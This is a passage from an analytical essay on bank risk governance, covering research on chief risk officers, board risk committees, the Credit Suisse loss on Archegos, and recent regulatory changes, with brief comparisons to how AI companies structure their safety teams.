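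But the persistence came mostly from the fifth of banks that did worst in 1998, and it was absent among the smaller half of banks in the sample. If performance in the two crises had been unrelated, about 39 banks would have been in the worst third both times, but 51 were. More than half of the banks in the worst third in 1998 were not in it the second time.

Those 51 banks' assets grew 45% faster than other banks' in the three years before the 1998 crisis, and 70% faster in the three years before the later one. The 51 banks also relied more on short-term borrowing, which lenders can withdraw quickly. On the business-model view, their leaders chose fast growth and fragile funding together before both crises, and growth did not make the banks less cautious.

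Fahlenbrach and colleagues did not measure risk functions. A bank whose lenders ignored its risk officers in both 1998 and 2006 would have produced the same pattern. A summary of the published paper, in Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2012), attributes the results to persistence in "risk culture and/or aspects of its business model", without separating the two. The researchers also accept that some banks may have learned from 1998 and bought assets that looked safer but turned out badly.

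Evidence linking the 1998 losses to risk functions is mixed. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the hardest-hit banks did not strengthen their risk functions more than others did, which is consistent with each bank having a stable appetite for risk. But if appetite determined both losses and structure, banks with a board risk committee in 2006 should have lost less in 1998. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found no such difference. This is only modest evidence against the view, because the existence of a committee is a crude measure of a risk function.

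### Boards that wanted more risk

The advice that a CRO should report to the board assumes that directors want less risk than the chief executive. Beltratti and Stulz (2009), in *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, give reason to doubt this. They studied 98 banks in 20 countries, each with assets above $50 billion. They scored each bank's board at the end of 2006 on 25 attributes from a commercial governance rating, such as director independence and committee composition. A higher score meant a board more favourable to shareholders.

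Each extra point on a bank's board score was associated with a share return about 5 percentage points lower from July 2007 to December 2008. The worst-performing quarter of banks had an average score of 13.8, compared with 10.8 for the best quarter, so the difference in board scores could account for about 15 percentage points of the 71-point gap between their returns.

The banks that later collapsed had pleased their shareholders. The quarter of banks that later did worst had returned 33% in 2006, while the quarter that later did best had returned only 8%. Todesco reports in *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis* that the published version of the study, which covers 164 banks in 32 countries, shows a smaller gap in the same direction, 39% against 26%.

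*Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, Beltratti and Stulz's short account of their published paper (2012), offers two explanations. Either the conventional idea of a good board is wrong, or boards that fit it backed risks that the market was rewarding and that later went bad. Beltratti and Stulz favour the second because returns reversed. The evidence counts against a third explanation, that these boards merely forced managers to admit bad news sooner. Banks that had already disclosed bad news should have fared better with investors in the month after Lehman's bankruptcy, but the banks with these boards did worse then too.

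Evidence from before the crisis is more useful, because bad luck cannot explain it. In slides on the larger sample, also titled *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*, Beltratti and Stulz report that banks with better-rated governance were already closer to default, with less capital and profit to cover normal swings in their earnings.

A board may want more risk than management because the two stand to lose different things. A chief executive has a job, a reputation and often much personal wealth tied to one bank, while shareholders can spread their money over many firms and lose no more than they put in. Stulz argues that managers, left alone, might take less risk than shareholders want. He cites research finding that banks were less likely to need a government bailout when their managers were better protected from shareholders.

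Aebi and colleagues' comparison of reporting lines at thirteen banks suggests that structure does matter, but proponents of the business-model explanation would say that cautious boards had asked their CROs to report to them. Becht, Bolton and Röell (2011) reviewed the wider evidence in *Why Bank Governance is Different* and concluded that banks with stronger risk officers lost less on average, as did banks with less independent boards. A CRO's access to the board is therefore valuable only if the directors want to prevent the losses. Directors who answer to shareholders may have little reason to worry about losses that fall on outsiders.

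### Pay that follows risk

Pay may also follow from a firm's appetite for risk. *Yesterday's Heroes* (Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman, 2010) studied the five highest-paid managers at financial firms from 1992 to 2008. Differences in pay that were not explained by a firm's size or line of business lasted for years. Bear Stearns, Lehman, Countrywide and AIG consistently paid well, while Wells Fargo and Berkshire Hathaway paid low or moderate amounts. Differences in risk also lasted, and a firm's riskiness around the time it listed its shares helped predict its riskiness much later.

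Many politicians blamed pay for the risks. Cheng and colleagues reverse this with a standard model, in which a manager's expected total pay is

T = u + c + (γ/2)β²σ².

Here u is what the manager could get elsewhere, c is the cost of the effort, γ is the manager's dislike of risk, β is the manager's share of the firm's results, and σ is the volatility of those results. The last term is compensation for bearing risk. If one firm's results are twice as volatile as another's and both give their managers the same share, the more volatile firm must pay four times as much of this compensation, perhaps $4 million instead of $1 million. A risky strategy can therefore lead to high pay even when nothing is wrong with the pay scheme.

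The data fit this fairly well. Managers at risky firms held stakes similar to those of managers elsewhere but earned more. A rise of one standard deviation in a firm's earlier market risk was associated with 0.27 standard deviations more pay. Large institutional investors owned more of the risky firms. Neither pay nor risk was related to the usual measures of managers' protection from shareholders, although most of those measures cover only takeover defences. Cheng and colleagues conclude that shareholders demanded the riskier strategies.

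This weakens one component of the Risk Management Index, the CRO's pay divided by the chief executive's. If risky firms pay their chief executives more, the ratio will tend to be lower at those firms, however much power the CRO has. If these differences between firms last, the ratio would be linked to tail risk across banks, but not within a single bank over time. Ellul and Yerramilli's results for the pay ratio roughly fit this pattern.

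### What the view predicts for any company

If leaders' aims determine structure, strong risk functions will appear mostly where leaders already want them. An AI company whose founders fear dangerous models will tend both to give its safety team high rank and to release models carefully. An outsider comparing it with a less careful rival could easily credit the team's rank for caution the founders would have shown anyway.

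The function will then weaken when the leaders' aims change. Stulz expects a bank's appetite for risk to shift as its opportunities do, and rapid growth is a large shift in opportunities. Suppose a three-month delay costs a company €50 million in revenue one year and €600 million the next. Leaders who value safety as much as before may decide that the second delay is too expensive. They can raise a limit, grant exceptions or appoint a more accommodating head, all without abolishing the function. The persistence that Fahlenbrach and colleagues found gives limited reassurance, because their banks had all been listed for at least eight years. A young, fast-growing firm has had less time to settle into any appetite.

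If this view is right, a company also cannot become as cautious as another firm by copying its organisation chart. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it possible to test this. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a board risk committee by July 2015, and those with at least $50 billion to name a CRO by January 2015. Some banks already met these requirements, so the law forced only the others to change.

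Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three other economists compared the change in risk at banks forced to comply with Dodd-Frank's risk oversight rules with the change at banks that already complied (*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). For risk committees, they also compared the forced banks with banks below the $10 billion threshold that had no committee. Of 120 estimates, 3% showed significantly lower risk, roughly what chance would produce, 14% showed significantly higher risk, and the rest showed no significant effect.

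Stulz and colleagues also found no fall in risk at banks that the law required to adopt a committee. Banks that set one up voluntarily had smaller losses on their worst days, though their share prices were more volatile overall. Those whose committees had more expertise in risk also had fewer bad loans. These results are close to what the business-model explanation predicts.

The law is a better test of the effect of having a committee or a CRO than of giving them power. A bank could comply by appointing a CRO whom its lending staff ignored, and the blog acknowledges that some banks may have treated the requirement as a nuisance. Yet Stulz and colleagues concluded from interviews with committee chairs that the committees do monitor actively. Chairs are not neutral judges of their own committees, but if they are right, the committees required by law may have monitored actively and held their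 banks to the level of risk that the owners wanted.

### Whether structure can slow a change of aims

Even if owners choose how much risk a bank should take, someone has to keep thousands of lenders and traders close to that level. In *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, Ellul (2015) says the board sets the level of risk, and the risk function measures and controls what the bank actually takes. He accepts that research has not proved causation and that a bank's governance seems to determine how strong its risk function is. But a risk function that depends on the leaders' wishes can still prevent losses they did not want. Stulz cites a study of a bank that paid its loan officers by volume, in which checks by risk managers reduced defaults.

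Even if leaders set up a strong risk function because they want caution, its structure can slow them down, or expose them, when they stop wanting it. Suppose a chief executive wants to double the bank's limit on property lending. If the risk function is weak, she can tell the lenders to go ahead that afternoon. If only the board can raise the limit or dismiss the chief risk officer (CRO), she has to put a proposal to the directors, the CRO can object in writing, and the minutes will show who voted for it. She may still win, but the delay gives opponents time to organise, and a supervisor who reads the minutes learns before the losses arrive that the bank's appetite for risk has changed.

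Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy in February 2026 shows that structure can expose a change without preventing it. The old and new policies were both public, so outsiders could see that the company had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

Dodd-Frank imposed new structures on banks whose owners' aims had not necessarily changed. To test whether structure can slow a change of aims, researchers would need to study firms whose leaders suddenly want more risk, perhaps after a takeover, and compare those where CROs already had stronger protections with those where they had weaker ones. The protections should differ for reasons other than the firms' own caution, such as national rules on who may dismiss a CRO. If structure only reflects appetite, risk should rise equally fast in both groups. If structure has its own effect, risk should rise later where CROs had more protection,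 or only after a visible fight over a limit, a budget or a dismissal. The test would require the dates on which CROs objected, executives overruled them and limits rose, which banks seldom publish.

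## The case that influence is won by daily work inside the business

A chief risk officer can object to a decision only after hearing of it, and lenders and traders settle most deals without telling anyone that senior. Some researchers have therefore studied risk staff at work to see whether managers consult them before a deal is done and use their advice. On this view, rank alone does not lead managers to consult risk staff, and staff whose work managers rely on may need little rank.

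*How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) follows risk managers at two UK-based banks from 2006 to 2011, before, during and after the financial crisis. The managers had similar ability and similar chances of gaining influence, but some became more influential than others.

Hall and colleagues examined how risk managers built personal connections with decision-makers and how they adopted, used and reworked tools, which the study calls toolmaking. Earlier research explained experts' influence by their connections and their place in the organisation. This study gives toolmaking a central role. In the researchers' account, experts inside a firm compete for managers' attention much as sellers compete in a market.

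Suppose two risk teams each build a model of losses on property loans. One sends the lenders a forty-page report every month. The other learns that lenders price each loan from a one-page sheet, and adds a line to it showing the loss if a fifth of the offices stay empty. When lenders complain that the line treats warehouses like offices, the team changes it. A year later, nobody prices a loan without that line. The second team has no veto, but its estimate affects every offer the bank makes, while the first team's model has no effect even though it may be better.

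Two banks are too few to show how often influence arises this way. The study also explains who gets managers' attention, which is different from who prevents losses, since managers may like a tool because it helps them do more business.

In an earlier paper, *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Anette Mikes, one of the three researchers, contrasts senior risk officers who act as "compliance champions", seeing that the bank meets its regulators' demands, with those who act as "business partners", helping managers make decisions. She also separates quantitative enthusiasts, who trust models to measure risk, from sceptics, who give more weight to judgement.

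### Records in place of restraint

The accounting scholar Michael Power doubts that much of this work restrains anybody. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), he criticises enterprise risk management, the practice of gathering all of a firm's risks into one system and comparing them with the amount of risk it has said it will accept. He argues that it follows the "logic of the audit trail". Staff fill in forms, record breaches, obtain signatures and file minutes. An inspector can later confirm that every step took place, even if nobody refused or reduced a single trade. Power thinks the security this provides is limited at best and illusory at worst.

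Power also thinks boards misunderstand risk appetite when they treat it as a number they have set. He sees it as the result of what people in the firm value and how they deal with one another every day. He faults risk systems for covering only the firm itself, when much of the danger comes from connections between firms.

Power's later essay, *Artefacts of risk management*, gives more weight to individual choice. It describes risk staff who sometimes resist the pressure to produce auditable records and sometimes give in to it. Mikes's wider fieldwork, which included two detailed case studies and 53 further interviews at major banks over most of the 2000s, also suggests that the outcome varies. Some risk functions kept expanding their use of measurement, while others concentrated on giving top managers scenarios and expert opinions about new dangers.

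### What a risk team gains and loses by working closely with the business

A risk officer who sits with the traders hears about a deal while it is still an idea and easy to change. If her suggestions help, the traders bring her the next deal early too. But they will keep doing this only if most deals go ahead. She learns to approve deals with conditions, gets to know the clients, and begins to worry about losing them. Eventually a flat refusal would damage the relationships that give her influence, so she saves it for extreme cases and may fail to recognise one.

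In *Risk Management*, Kaplan and Mikes defend this kind of involvement. They argue that good risk management adds value by letting firms take on riskier projects, though it must overcome strong individual and organisational biases. One such bias is the officer's own wish to see the project succeed.

A risk officer in a separate department can refuse traders more easily because she owes them nothing, but they choose when to tell her about a deal and what to include. By the time she sees it, someone may have promised the client an answer by Friday, so refusing would lose the bank the deal and perhaps the client. Senior managers overrule her more often, and traders learn to bring her only finished deals, so she has fewer and fewer chances to use her independence.

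AI companies face the same choice, as OpenAI did when it placed safety teams under research. Banks often try to get both benefits by keeping one risk team inside the business and another outside it. Credit Suisse had this arrangement when it lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, Archegos Capital Management, in March 2021.

### How Credit Suisse came to depend on one client

Archegos was a family office, a firm that invested the money of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang and his family. Four directors from Credit Suisse's group, American and British boards oversaw the inquiry into the bank's loss. Their lawyers and advisers interviewed more than 80 people and collected over 10 million documents for the bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). The report blames managers and risk staff and finds little wrong with the design of the controls. That conclusion suited the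 directors, because boards are responsible for the design. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, was harsher, and concluded in *Archegos* (2023) that the bank had seriously and systematically broken the legal requirements on its organisation.

Archegos mostly used total return swaps, in which the bank paid Archegos any rise in the price of a share and Archegos paid the bank any fall. The bank also bought the share, so its gains and losses cancelled out as long as Archegos could pay. If Archegos failed, the bank would be left with falling shares and whatever collateral, or margin, it had collected at the start.

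In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to cut Archegos's starting margin on swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. It also fixed the margin in dollars for the life of each swap, typically two years. On $100 of shares, the bank held $7.50 in margin. If the shares rose to $150, Archegos could withdraw its $50 gain and the bank would still hold $7.50, now 5% of the position. If Archegos then failed and the shares fell by 20% before the bank could sell them, the bank would lose $30 on the shares and have only $7.50 to cover the loss.

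The bank earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020 for taking this risk. At that rate, it would have needed about 340 years to earn back its loss.

Prime Services, the business that served hedge funds, had its own risk unit, which approved margins and dealt directly with clients. The separate credit risk department set two limits for Archegos. One capped "potential exposure", the most the bank should lose if the client defaulted, excluding the worst 5% of outcomes. The other capped the loss, after deducting margin, in a hypothetical market crash. At the start of 2020, the first limit was $20 million and the second was $250 million. The table lists the warnings from then on.

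| Date | What risk staff saw | Whom they told | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure of $203 million, ten times the limit | The risk unit inside Prime Services | The unit replied that it was comfortable with the margins |
| July–August 2020 | Crash loss of $828 million, more than three times the limit | The same unit | Credit staff agreed to test against a milder crash, and the loss was still nearly twice the limit |
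| 29 September 2020 | Large, concentrated positions and heavy borrowing | The investment bank's committee on risky clients | The committee set no deadline and no date to return to the case |
| October 2020 | Crash loss of $799 million, against a British subsidiary's limit of $400 million | The subsidiary's credit and risk heads | They raised the limit to $900 million for a time |
| January–February 2021 | A riskier client that still exceeded its limits | The investment bank's CRO | He approved a potential exposure limit of $50 million, and credit staff doubled the crash limit to $500 million |
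| February 2021 | A need for about $1 billion more margin | The risk unit inside Prime Services | The unit asked Archegos for $750 million and got $500 million |
| 8 March 2021 | A $21 billion portfolio, four times the next largest of its kind | The committee on risky clients | It wanted adjustable margins within weeks, or failing that another $250 million |
| 11–19 March 2021 | Archegos withdrawing $2.4 billion of gains | Both risk teams had to approve | They approved every payment |

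Archegos told Credit Suisse on 24 March that it could not meet the next day's margin call, and the bank declared it in default two days later.

### What the case shows about rank

The bank's chief risk and compliance officer sat on the executive board and ran both functions for the whole group. She recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of 24 March. FINMA found that by then the bank's position was worth $24 billion, more than half of the group's equity. Her seat on the executive board would still have raised the bank's score on an index like Ellul and Yerramilli's.

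Reporting to the board, as Aebi and colleagues recommend, would not have helped an officer who had nothing to report. The directors had seen the name Archegos once, on page 47 of an appendix in December 2020, and the minutes record no discussion of it.

The investment bank's own CRO had both rank and information, which makes him a harder case for the view that rank gives power. He co-chaired the committee on risky clients, attended both meetings about Archegos, and had approved the higher limits. Credit Suisse's investigators found no sign that he told his superior about the client. He was also CRO of the British subsidiaries that held the swaps, so the review involved one senior officer when it might have involved two.

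Higher rank in the credit team would have helped only if the people who held it had also grasped the danger. The members of the committee were senior enough to insist on the extra billion, but they asked for much less. Still, the people who saw the danger most clearly may have been too junior, and more senior people in the credit team might have got it. Of the 94 managing directors in the risk function in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021, and the bank filled about four-fifths of the vacancies by promoting its own staff. The investigators concluded that the remaining staff often lacked the knowledge or standing to withstand pressure from the business and its clients.

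### What it shows about closeness

The risk unit inside Prime Services worked beside the business every day, which gave it access. But after the unit's head died in an accident in February 2020, the business replaced him with a salesman who had looked after Archegos for several years and had never held a risk job. The new head remained the bank's main contact with Archegos. In September the credit analyst who covered Archegos warned his own supervisor that everyone in the unit he trusted "to have a backbone" had gone.

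When the credit team asked for another $1 billion in February 2021, the unit's head said this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The next day, engineers told him that the rules already governing Archegos's other account at the bank would require an extra $3 billion. The investigators found no evidence that he gave this figure to the credit team. Instead, he asked one of his analysts for gentler rules, which would require about $1.3 billion. Archegos did not answer the proposal for weeks, then cancelled three calls about it.

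The same analyst's example shows that people who work closely with the business can still raise concerns. On 18 February he warned his boss that other banks held the same shares for Archegos, that all of them would try to sell at once if trouble came, and that a general increase in margins could itself force a sale. This warning from inside the business clearly described how the losses could happen, but his boss later said he had not focused on that part of the message. The credit analyst gave his supervisors a similar warning the next day, but nobody raised it at the March committee meeting.

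The credit department reported separately from the sales business, but its staff also adopted the salesman's reasoning. When they asked for a higher limit for the subsidiary in October 2020, they argued that a sudden increase in margin might irreversibly damage the client relationship. FINMA likewise found that the responsible employees acted in the client's favour when Archegos exceeded its limits.

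Meanwhile the credit team's distance from the business limited what it could see, as is usual for such teams. Its main system showed the total size of a client's portfolio but not the individual shares, and it received checked figures on crash losses only once a month. It had to ask the unit inside Prime Services for anything more specific. That unit could not see the confidential accounts that clients gave the credit team. Dividing the work this way left both teams with incomplete information, and the independent credit team relied for details on a unit that was not independent.

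Good relations also kept the Archegos problem from reaching more senior managers. Credit Suisse had created its committee on risky clients after another fund's default cost it $214 million in 2020. Under the committee's rules, a case went to the investment bank's chief executive only if members could not agree. Members described the discussions as "collegial", and those from other businesses mostly deferred to the people who covered Archegos, so the committee agreed and did not escalate the case.

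### Which tools people used

Credit Suisse's risk measures support Hall and colleagues' emphasis on tools, mainly by showing what happens when tools fail. In January 2020 the bank changed its model of potential exposure, and data errors produced some results that were far too high. Staff in both teams learned to doubt large numbers or to spend weeks investigating them. So when the model showed Archegos at 26 times its limit in August, they gave the result little weight. The model's results could also be too low. Three weeks before the default, it put the potential exposure at about $220,000, partly because Archegos had just added margin.

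The crash test had more influence, but it encouraged the wrong remedy. It assumed that all shares in a market fell together, so Archegos could improve its result by betting against a share index. Suppose a client holds $5 billion of shares in five companies and bets $3 billion against the index. If every share falls by 20%, the client loses $1 billion on the companies and gains $600 million on the index, so it loses $400 million overall. If only the five companies fall by 20%, it loses $1 billion. Both risk teams encouraged Archegos to add such bets. Its test results improved for a while, but the danger from a few large holdings remained.

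Power's argument fits the committees especially well. Archegos appeared a total of 45 times in the papers of four risk committees in 2020 and early 2021. It came up in the minutes of eight meetings, always briefly and with assurances that somebody was managing the risk. The figures were four to six weeks old. Each time managers raised a limit, the recorded breach shrank or disappeared, but FINMA points out that the possible loss grew.

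An excessive appetite for risk is also part of the explanation. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) describes a bank whose board and executives gave its divisions a great deal of autonomy and set requirements that were too lax. This helps explain why the business could resist its risk staff for so long. It explains the Archegos position less well, because executives who had never heard of Archegos cannot have chosen to risk half the group's equity on it for $16 million a year.

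After the default, Credit Suisse began to require employees to pass on bad news instead of leaving the decision to them. Under the new procedure, a breach of more than $10 million in potential exposure would go to the executive board if staff had not resolved it within five days, and then to the directors' risk committee. The bank's records had shown Archegos in breach for 169 days. The bank also required that the chair of the risk committee be told whenever the business tried to appeal to a risk officer's superiors. Such rules let risk staff work closely with the business without having to choose between keeping a colleague's goodwill and giving a warning. However, they work only while the limit stays the same. The procedure covered temporary increases, but a permanent one, like the increase for Archegos in February 2021, could still eliminate a breach before anyone had to report it.

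## The case that only outside compulsion keeps risk functions strong

Credit Suisse wrote its own new rules after the Archegos loss, so a later management could have relaxed them. The argument for outside compulsion is that firms eventually weaken their internal critics unless someone outside can punish them for it.

Chief executives who want to weaken a risk function seldom need to abolish it. They can leave vacancies unfilled, move the team under an executive who runs a business, or replace a stubborn risk officer with an agreeable one. The firm benefits at once, while any losses come later and may fall on other people. Suppose a bank can earn an extra €100 million by overruling its chief risk officer. If a supervisor has a one in five chance of finding out, a fine of €50 million costs the bank only €10 million on average. The fine would have to exceed €500 million before the bank could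 expect to lose money by overruling the officer. A much smaller penalty might be enough if the chief executive had to pay it personally.

A rule that binds every firm also removes the fear of losing business to less careful competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for no longer promising to pause on its own. Such a rule also gives risk officers an argument that works on colleagues who don't share their worries. A trader who thinks a position is safe may still reduce it if he knows examiners will ask about it.

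If this view is right, banks should become safer when a law forces them to strengthen their risk functions, and those functions should weaken when the law is relaxed. Researchers have studied what happened when American law became stricter. Regulators have since begun to relax it, which may eventually let researchers test the second prediction.

### What bank rules require

The Basel Committee's governance principles have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. Under the principles, dismissing a chief risk officer should require the board's approval, and the bank should announce the dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A chief executive who wants to remove a chief risk officer then has to explain the decision to someone outside the bank.

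| Rules | Banks covered | What they require for the risk officer |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee principles | Banks generally, through national rules | Stature, access to the board, and board approval of appointment and dismissal |
| Federal Reserve rules under the Dodd-Frank Act | American holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets | A board risk committee, and a CRO who reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive |
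| Heightened standards of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | National banks and federal savings associations with at least $50 billion in assets, and some smaller ones | Rank one level below the chief executive, unrestricted access to the board, and board control of hiring, removal and pay |
| Britain's Senior Managers Regime | All British banks | The regulator's approval before taking the job, and personal liability |

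Dodd-Frank originally required listed banks with $10 billion in assets to have risk committees, but Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018 (CLS Blue Sky Blog). The Federal Reserve's rules require a chief risk officer's pay to be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). At holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, the risk committee must deal only with risk and must receive reports from the chief risk officer at least quarterly (Code of Federal Regulations).

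The dual reporting line was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026. It is a compromise in which the CRO can go to the directors but still works for the chief executive. In Aebi and colleagues' small sample, banks whose CROs reported to the board did best and those whose CROs reported to the chief executive did worst, so it isn't clear which result applies to a CRO who reports to both.

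The heightened standards of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, go furthest in protecting an internal critic. An executive who runs one of the bank's businesses may not oversee the risk function. The function must tell the board or its risk committee about significant cases in which it disagrees with the chief executive about a risk, and about cases in which the chief executive breaks the bank's risk rules or fails to enforce them. A chief risk officer who stays silent about such a dispute therefore fails to meet the standards, which makes speaking up look less like disloyalty. The standards also make the function responsible for keeping enough staff to do its job, but they don't give it a veto over trades or loans.

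Britain relies more on personal liability. Since 2016, each senior manager of a British bank, including the CRO, has had a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Staley kept his job, but this is the kind of punishment that proponents of outside compulsion have in mind. Personal liability also gives CROs a reason to put objections in writing. Some of those objections will change decisions, but others will only protect the CRO who wrote them, as Power would expect.

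### What regulators loosened in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion (OCC, 2025). The number of covered banks would fall from 38 to eight, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold for Applying Heightened Standards* counts banking organisations, some of which own several banks, and gives a fall from 31 to five. The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that it considered highly complex or unusually risky. It had not finalised the change by early September 2026, though in April it had withdrawn separate guidelines on how large banks should plan for recovery from a crisis.

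The threshold matters especially for growing banks. Under the existing standards, a bank that crosses $50 billion has 18 months to comply. If it grows by 40% a year, it will have about $83 billion in assets by then. With a threshold of $700 billion, the standards wouldn't automatically apply to the same bank until nearly eight years after it passed $50 billion. Throughout that period of rapid growth, its board would have no guaranteed say in whether the CRO was dismissed.

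A second change limits when examiners can issue their main formal criticism, a "matter requiring attention". The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) describes a joint rule with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation that allows this criticism only if a bank has broken a banking law, or if an imprudent practice has materially harmed its finances or could reasonably be expected to do so. Examiners can raise anything less serious as a "supervisory observation", which the bank need not act on or show to its board.

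Suppose examiners find that a bank's CRO receives figures on large clients a month late, as happened at Credit Suisse, but nobody has lost money yet. If the examiners can make a formal criticism, the directors see it and the CRO can use it to ask for better systems. If they can only make an observation, the chief executive may ignore it. The new rule lets examiners show a lower level of harm at riskier banks, but they may struggle to show any expected harm when the client looks healthy and the shares are rising.

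Opponents of the rule warned that banks might improve their financial results at the expense of controls. They also said that poor procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied in the Federal Register (2026) that this second claim did not match their experience and that they expected banks to operate prudently. They argued that examiners should concentrate on material financial risks, citing the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Supporters of the rule complained that much of examiners' criticism concerned non-financial matters and took up a growing share of bank employees' time.

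The rule took effect on 2 November 2026. The Federal Reserve did not join it but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the change leaves banks more responsible for managing their own risks. Nearly 200 more banks may also qualify for on-site examinations every 18 months instead of every 12, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*.

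In July 2025, the British Treasury and regulators proposed simplifying the Senior Managers Regime, partly by reducing the number of jobs that need approval in advance.

### What happened when the law forced banks to act

Some of the largest American banks had risk committees and CROs well before Dodd-Frank required them, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*. Fifth Third Bancorp, for example, turned its compliance committee into a risk and compliance committee in 2003. Researchers could therefore compare the change in risk at such banks with the change at banks that added these roles and committees only because the law required them.

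*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) is the first version of the study that found no fall in risk at banks forced to comply. It covered 94 listed American banks with at least $3 billion in assets at some point between 2005 and 2015. Of these, 52 were above the $10 billion threshold both when the law passed in 2010 and when regulators measured size in 2014. By 2010, 38 of the 52 already had a risk committee, and the law forced the other 14 to set one up. The groups compared for CROs were much smaller, with 19 banks that already had one and only four that did not.

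The researchers estimated

Risk = β₀ + β₁Treated + β₂After + β₃(Treated × After) + controls.

Treated marks banks that the law forced to change, and After marks the years after they complied (for the other banks, the years after 2010). The key number is β₃, which measures how much more risk changed at the forced banks than at the others. Suppose the typical daily swing in share prices fell from 3.0% to 1.5% at banks that already had a committee, and from 2.8% to 1.6% at the forced banks. β₃ would then be +0.3 percentage points, because the swing fell by less at the forced banks. Other parts of Dodd-Frank, such as its limits on trading, applied to both groups, so they should distort β₃ only if they affected the two groups differently.

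For risk committees, β₃ was small and not statistically significant, whether the researchers measured risk by overall volatility or by losses on the worst days. They then compared forced banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it that had no committee, and again found no significant difference. They could not make this comparison for CROs because only three usable banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold.

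Daily volatility rose by 0.4 percentage points, or 23% of the median, at the banks forced to appoint CROs compared with the others. The estimate was significant at the 1% level, but it rests on four banks and lost its significance when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Banks that already had CROs had become more volatile than the others during the crisis, so their volatility had further to fall afterwards. That probably explains much of the apparent increase.

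Risk fell substantially at both groups of banks after the law passed. Much of the decline must be due to the end of the crisis, but stress tests and other new rules may have contributed. Outside compulsion could therefore have made banks safer without working through their risk officers.

*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, the published version of the study by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, also found no evidence of a causal effect. This does not directly contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that banks with stronger risk functions had smaller losses, because their index measured how strong the function was, while the later study used whether a bank had an executive with "risk" in the title. Ellul and Yerramilli also counted chief credit officers and chief compliance officers as chief risk officers, so by 2008 every bank in their sample had one.

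Banks may have given the new committees and officers no power. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also suggest that closer attention to risk may have led some banks to take less of it and others to take more. They cite research by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, who found that banks increased their use of risky derivatives after hiring a CRO between 1995 and 2010. Pernell and her colleagues attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people take more risks because having an expert on hand makes them feel responsible. If they are right, a bank with a weak risk officer can take more risk than it would with none.

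Stulz and colleagues divided large banks by when they set up a committee, treating those that did so before 2010 as volunteers and the rest as forced. The division is rough because some of the later banks might have acted without the law. They then used data from 2003 to 2018 to compare each bank before and after it adopted a committee. The forced banks showed no significant change in volatility, worst-day losses, bad loans or profits.

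Among the forced banks, those whose committees had more risk expertise had larger loan losses but also higher profits. So expertise may have helped these banks take more of the risk their owners wanted, as the business-model explanation predicts. Before the law existed, 24 of 61 banks with more than $10 billion in assets in 2006 had a risk committee, and those banks did no better than the others during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008.

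The researchers' 2017 interviews with 19 committee chairs, 14 of them at banks, suggest a drawback of compulsion. The chairs said that regulatory matters, including preparing for examinations and dealing with examiners' findings, took up an average of 54% of meeting time. It is less clear whether this left too little time for new dangers. The researchers had two language models read the bank transcripts. Where the models found clear evidence, one classified 38% of the chairs as having enough time for new issues and the other classified 75%.

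The same interviews also show how compulsion can help. Supervisors read the committees' minutes, which makes it hard for a committee to do nothing, and most chairs met regulators without the chief executive present. This means that regulators can also hear the concerns of a CRO who is losing an argument inside the bank.

Compulsion is clearly not the only reason banks set up risk committees. Most large banks had one before the law required it, and by 2018, 54% of banks below $10 billion had one too, although the law never covered them. None of the chairs said they would hand risk back to the audit committee if the requirement disappeared. Smaller banks may have been preparing to outgrow the threshold or responding to informal pressure from supervisors, but these figures are still hard to reconcile with the claim that firms keep risk functions only under compulsion.

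The studies provide less evidence on whether a law can give risk officers power. The Federal Reserve required CROs to report to both the risk committee and the chief executive, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from company filings whether CROs did so. Neither study tests the OCC's protection against dismissal, which is closer to what an internal critic needs. If the OCC does raise its threshold to $700 billion, about 30 banks will be free to drop that protection. Researchers could then compare what happens to CROs, and later to losses, at those banks and at the banks still covered.

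### What the law requires inside AI companies

Most legal duties on AI developers concern what they must tell outsiders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with the most computing power. They must publish and follow a frontier safety framework, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly send officials a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

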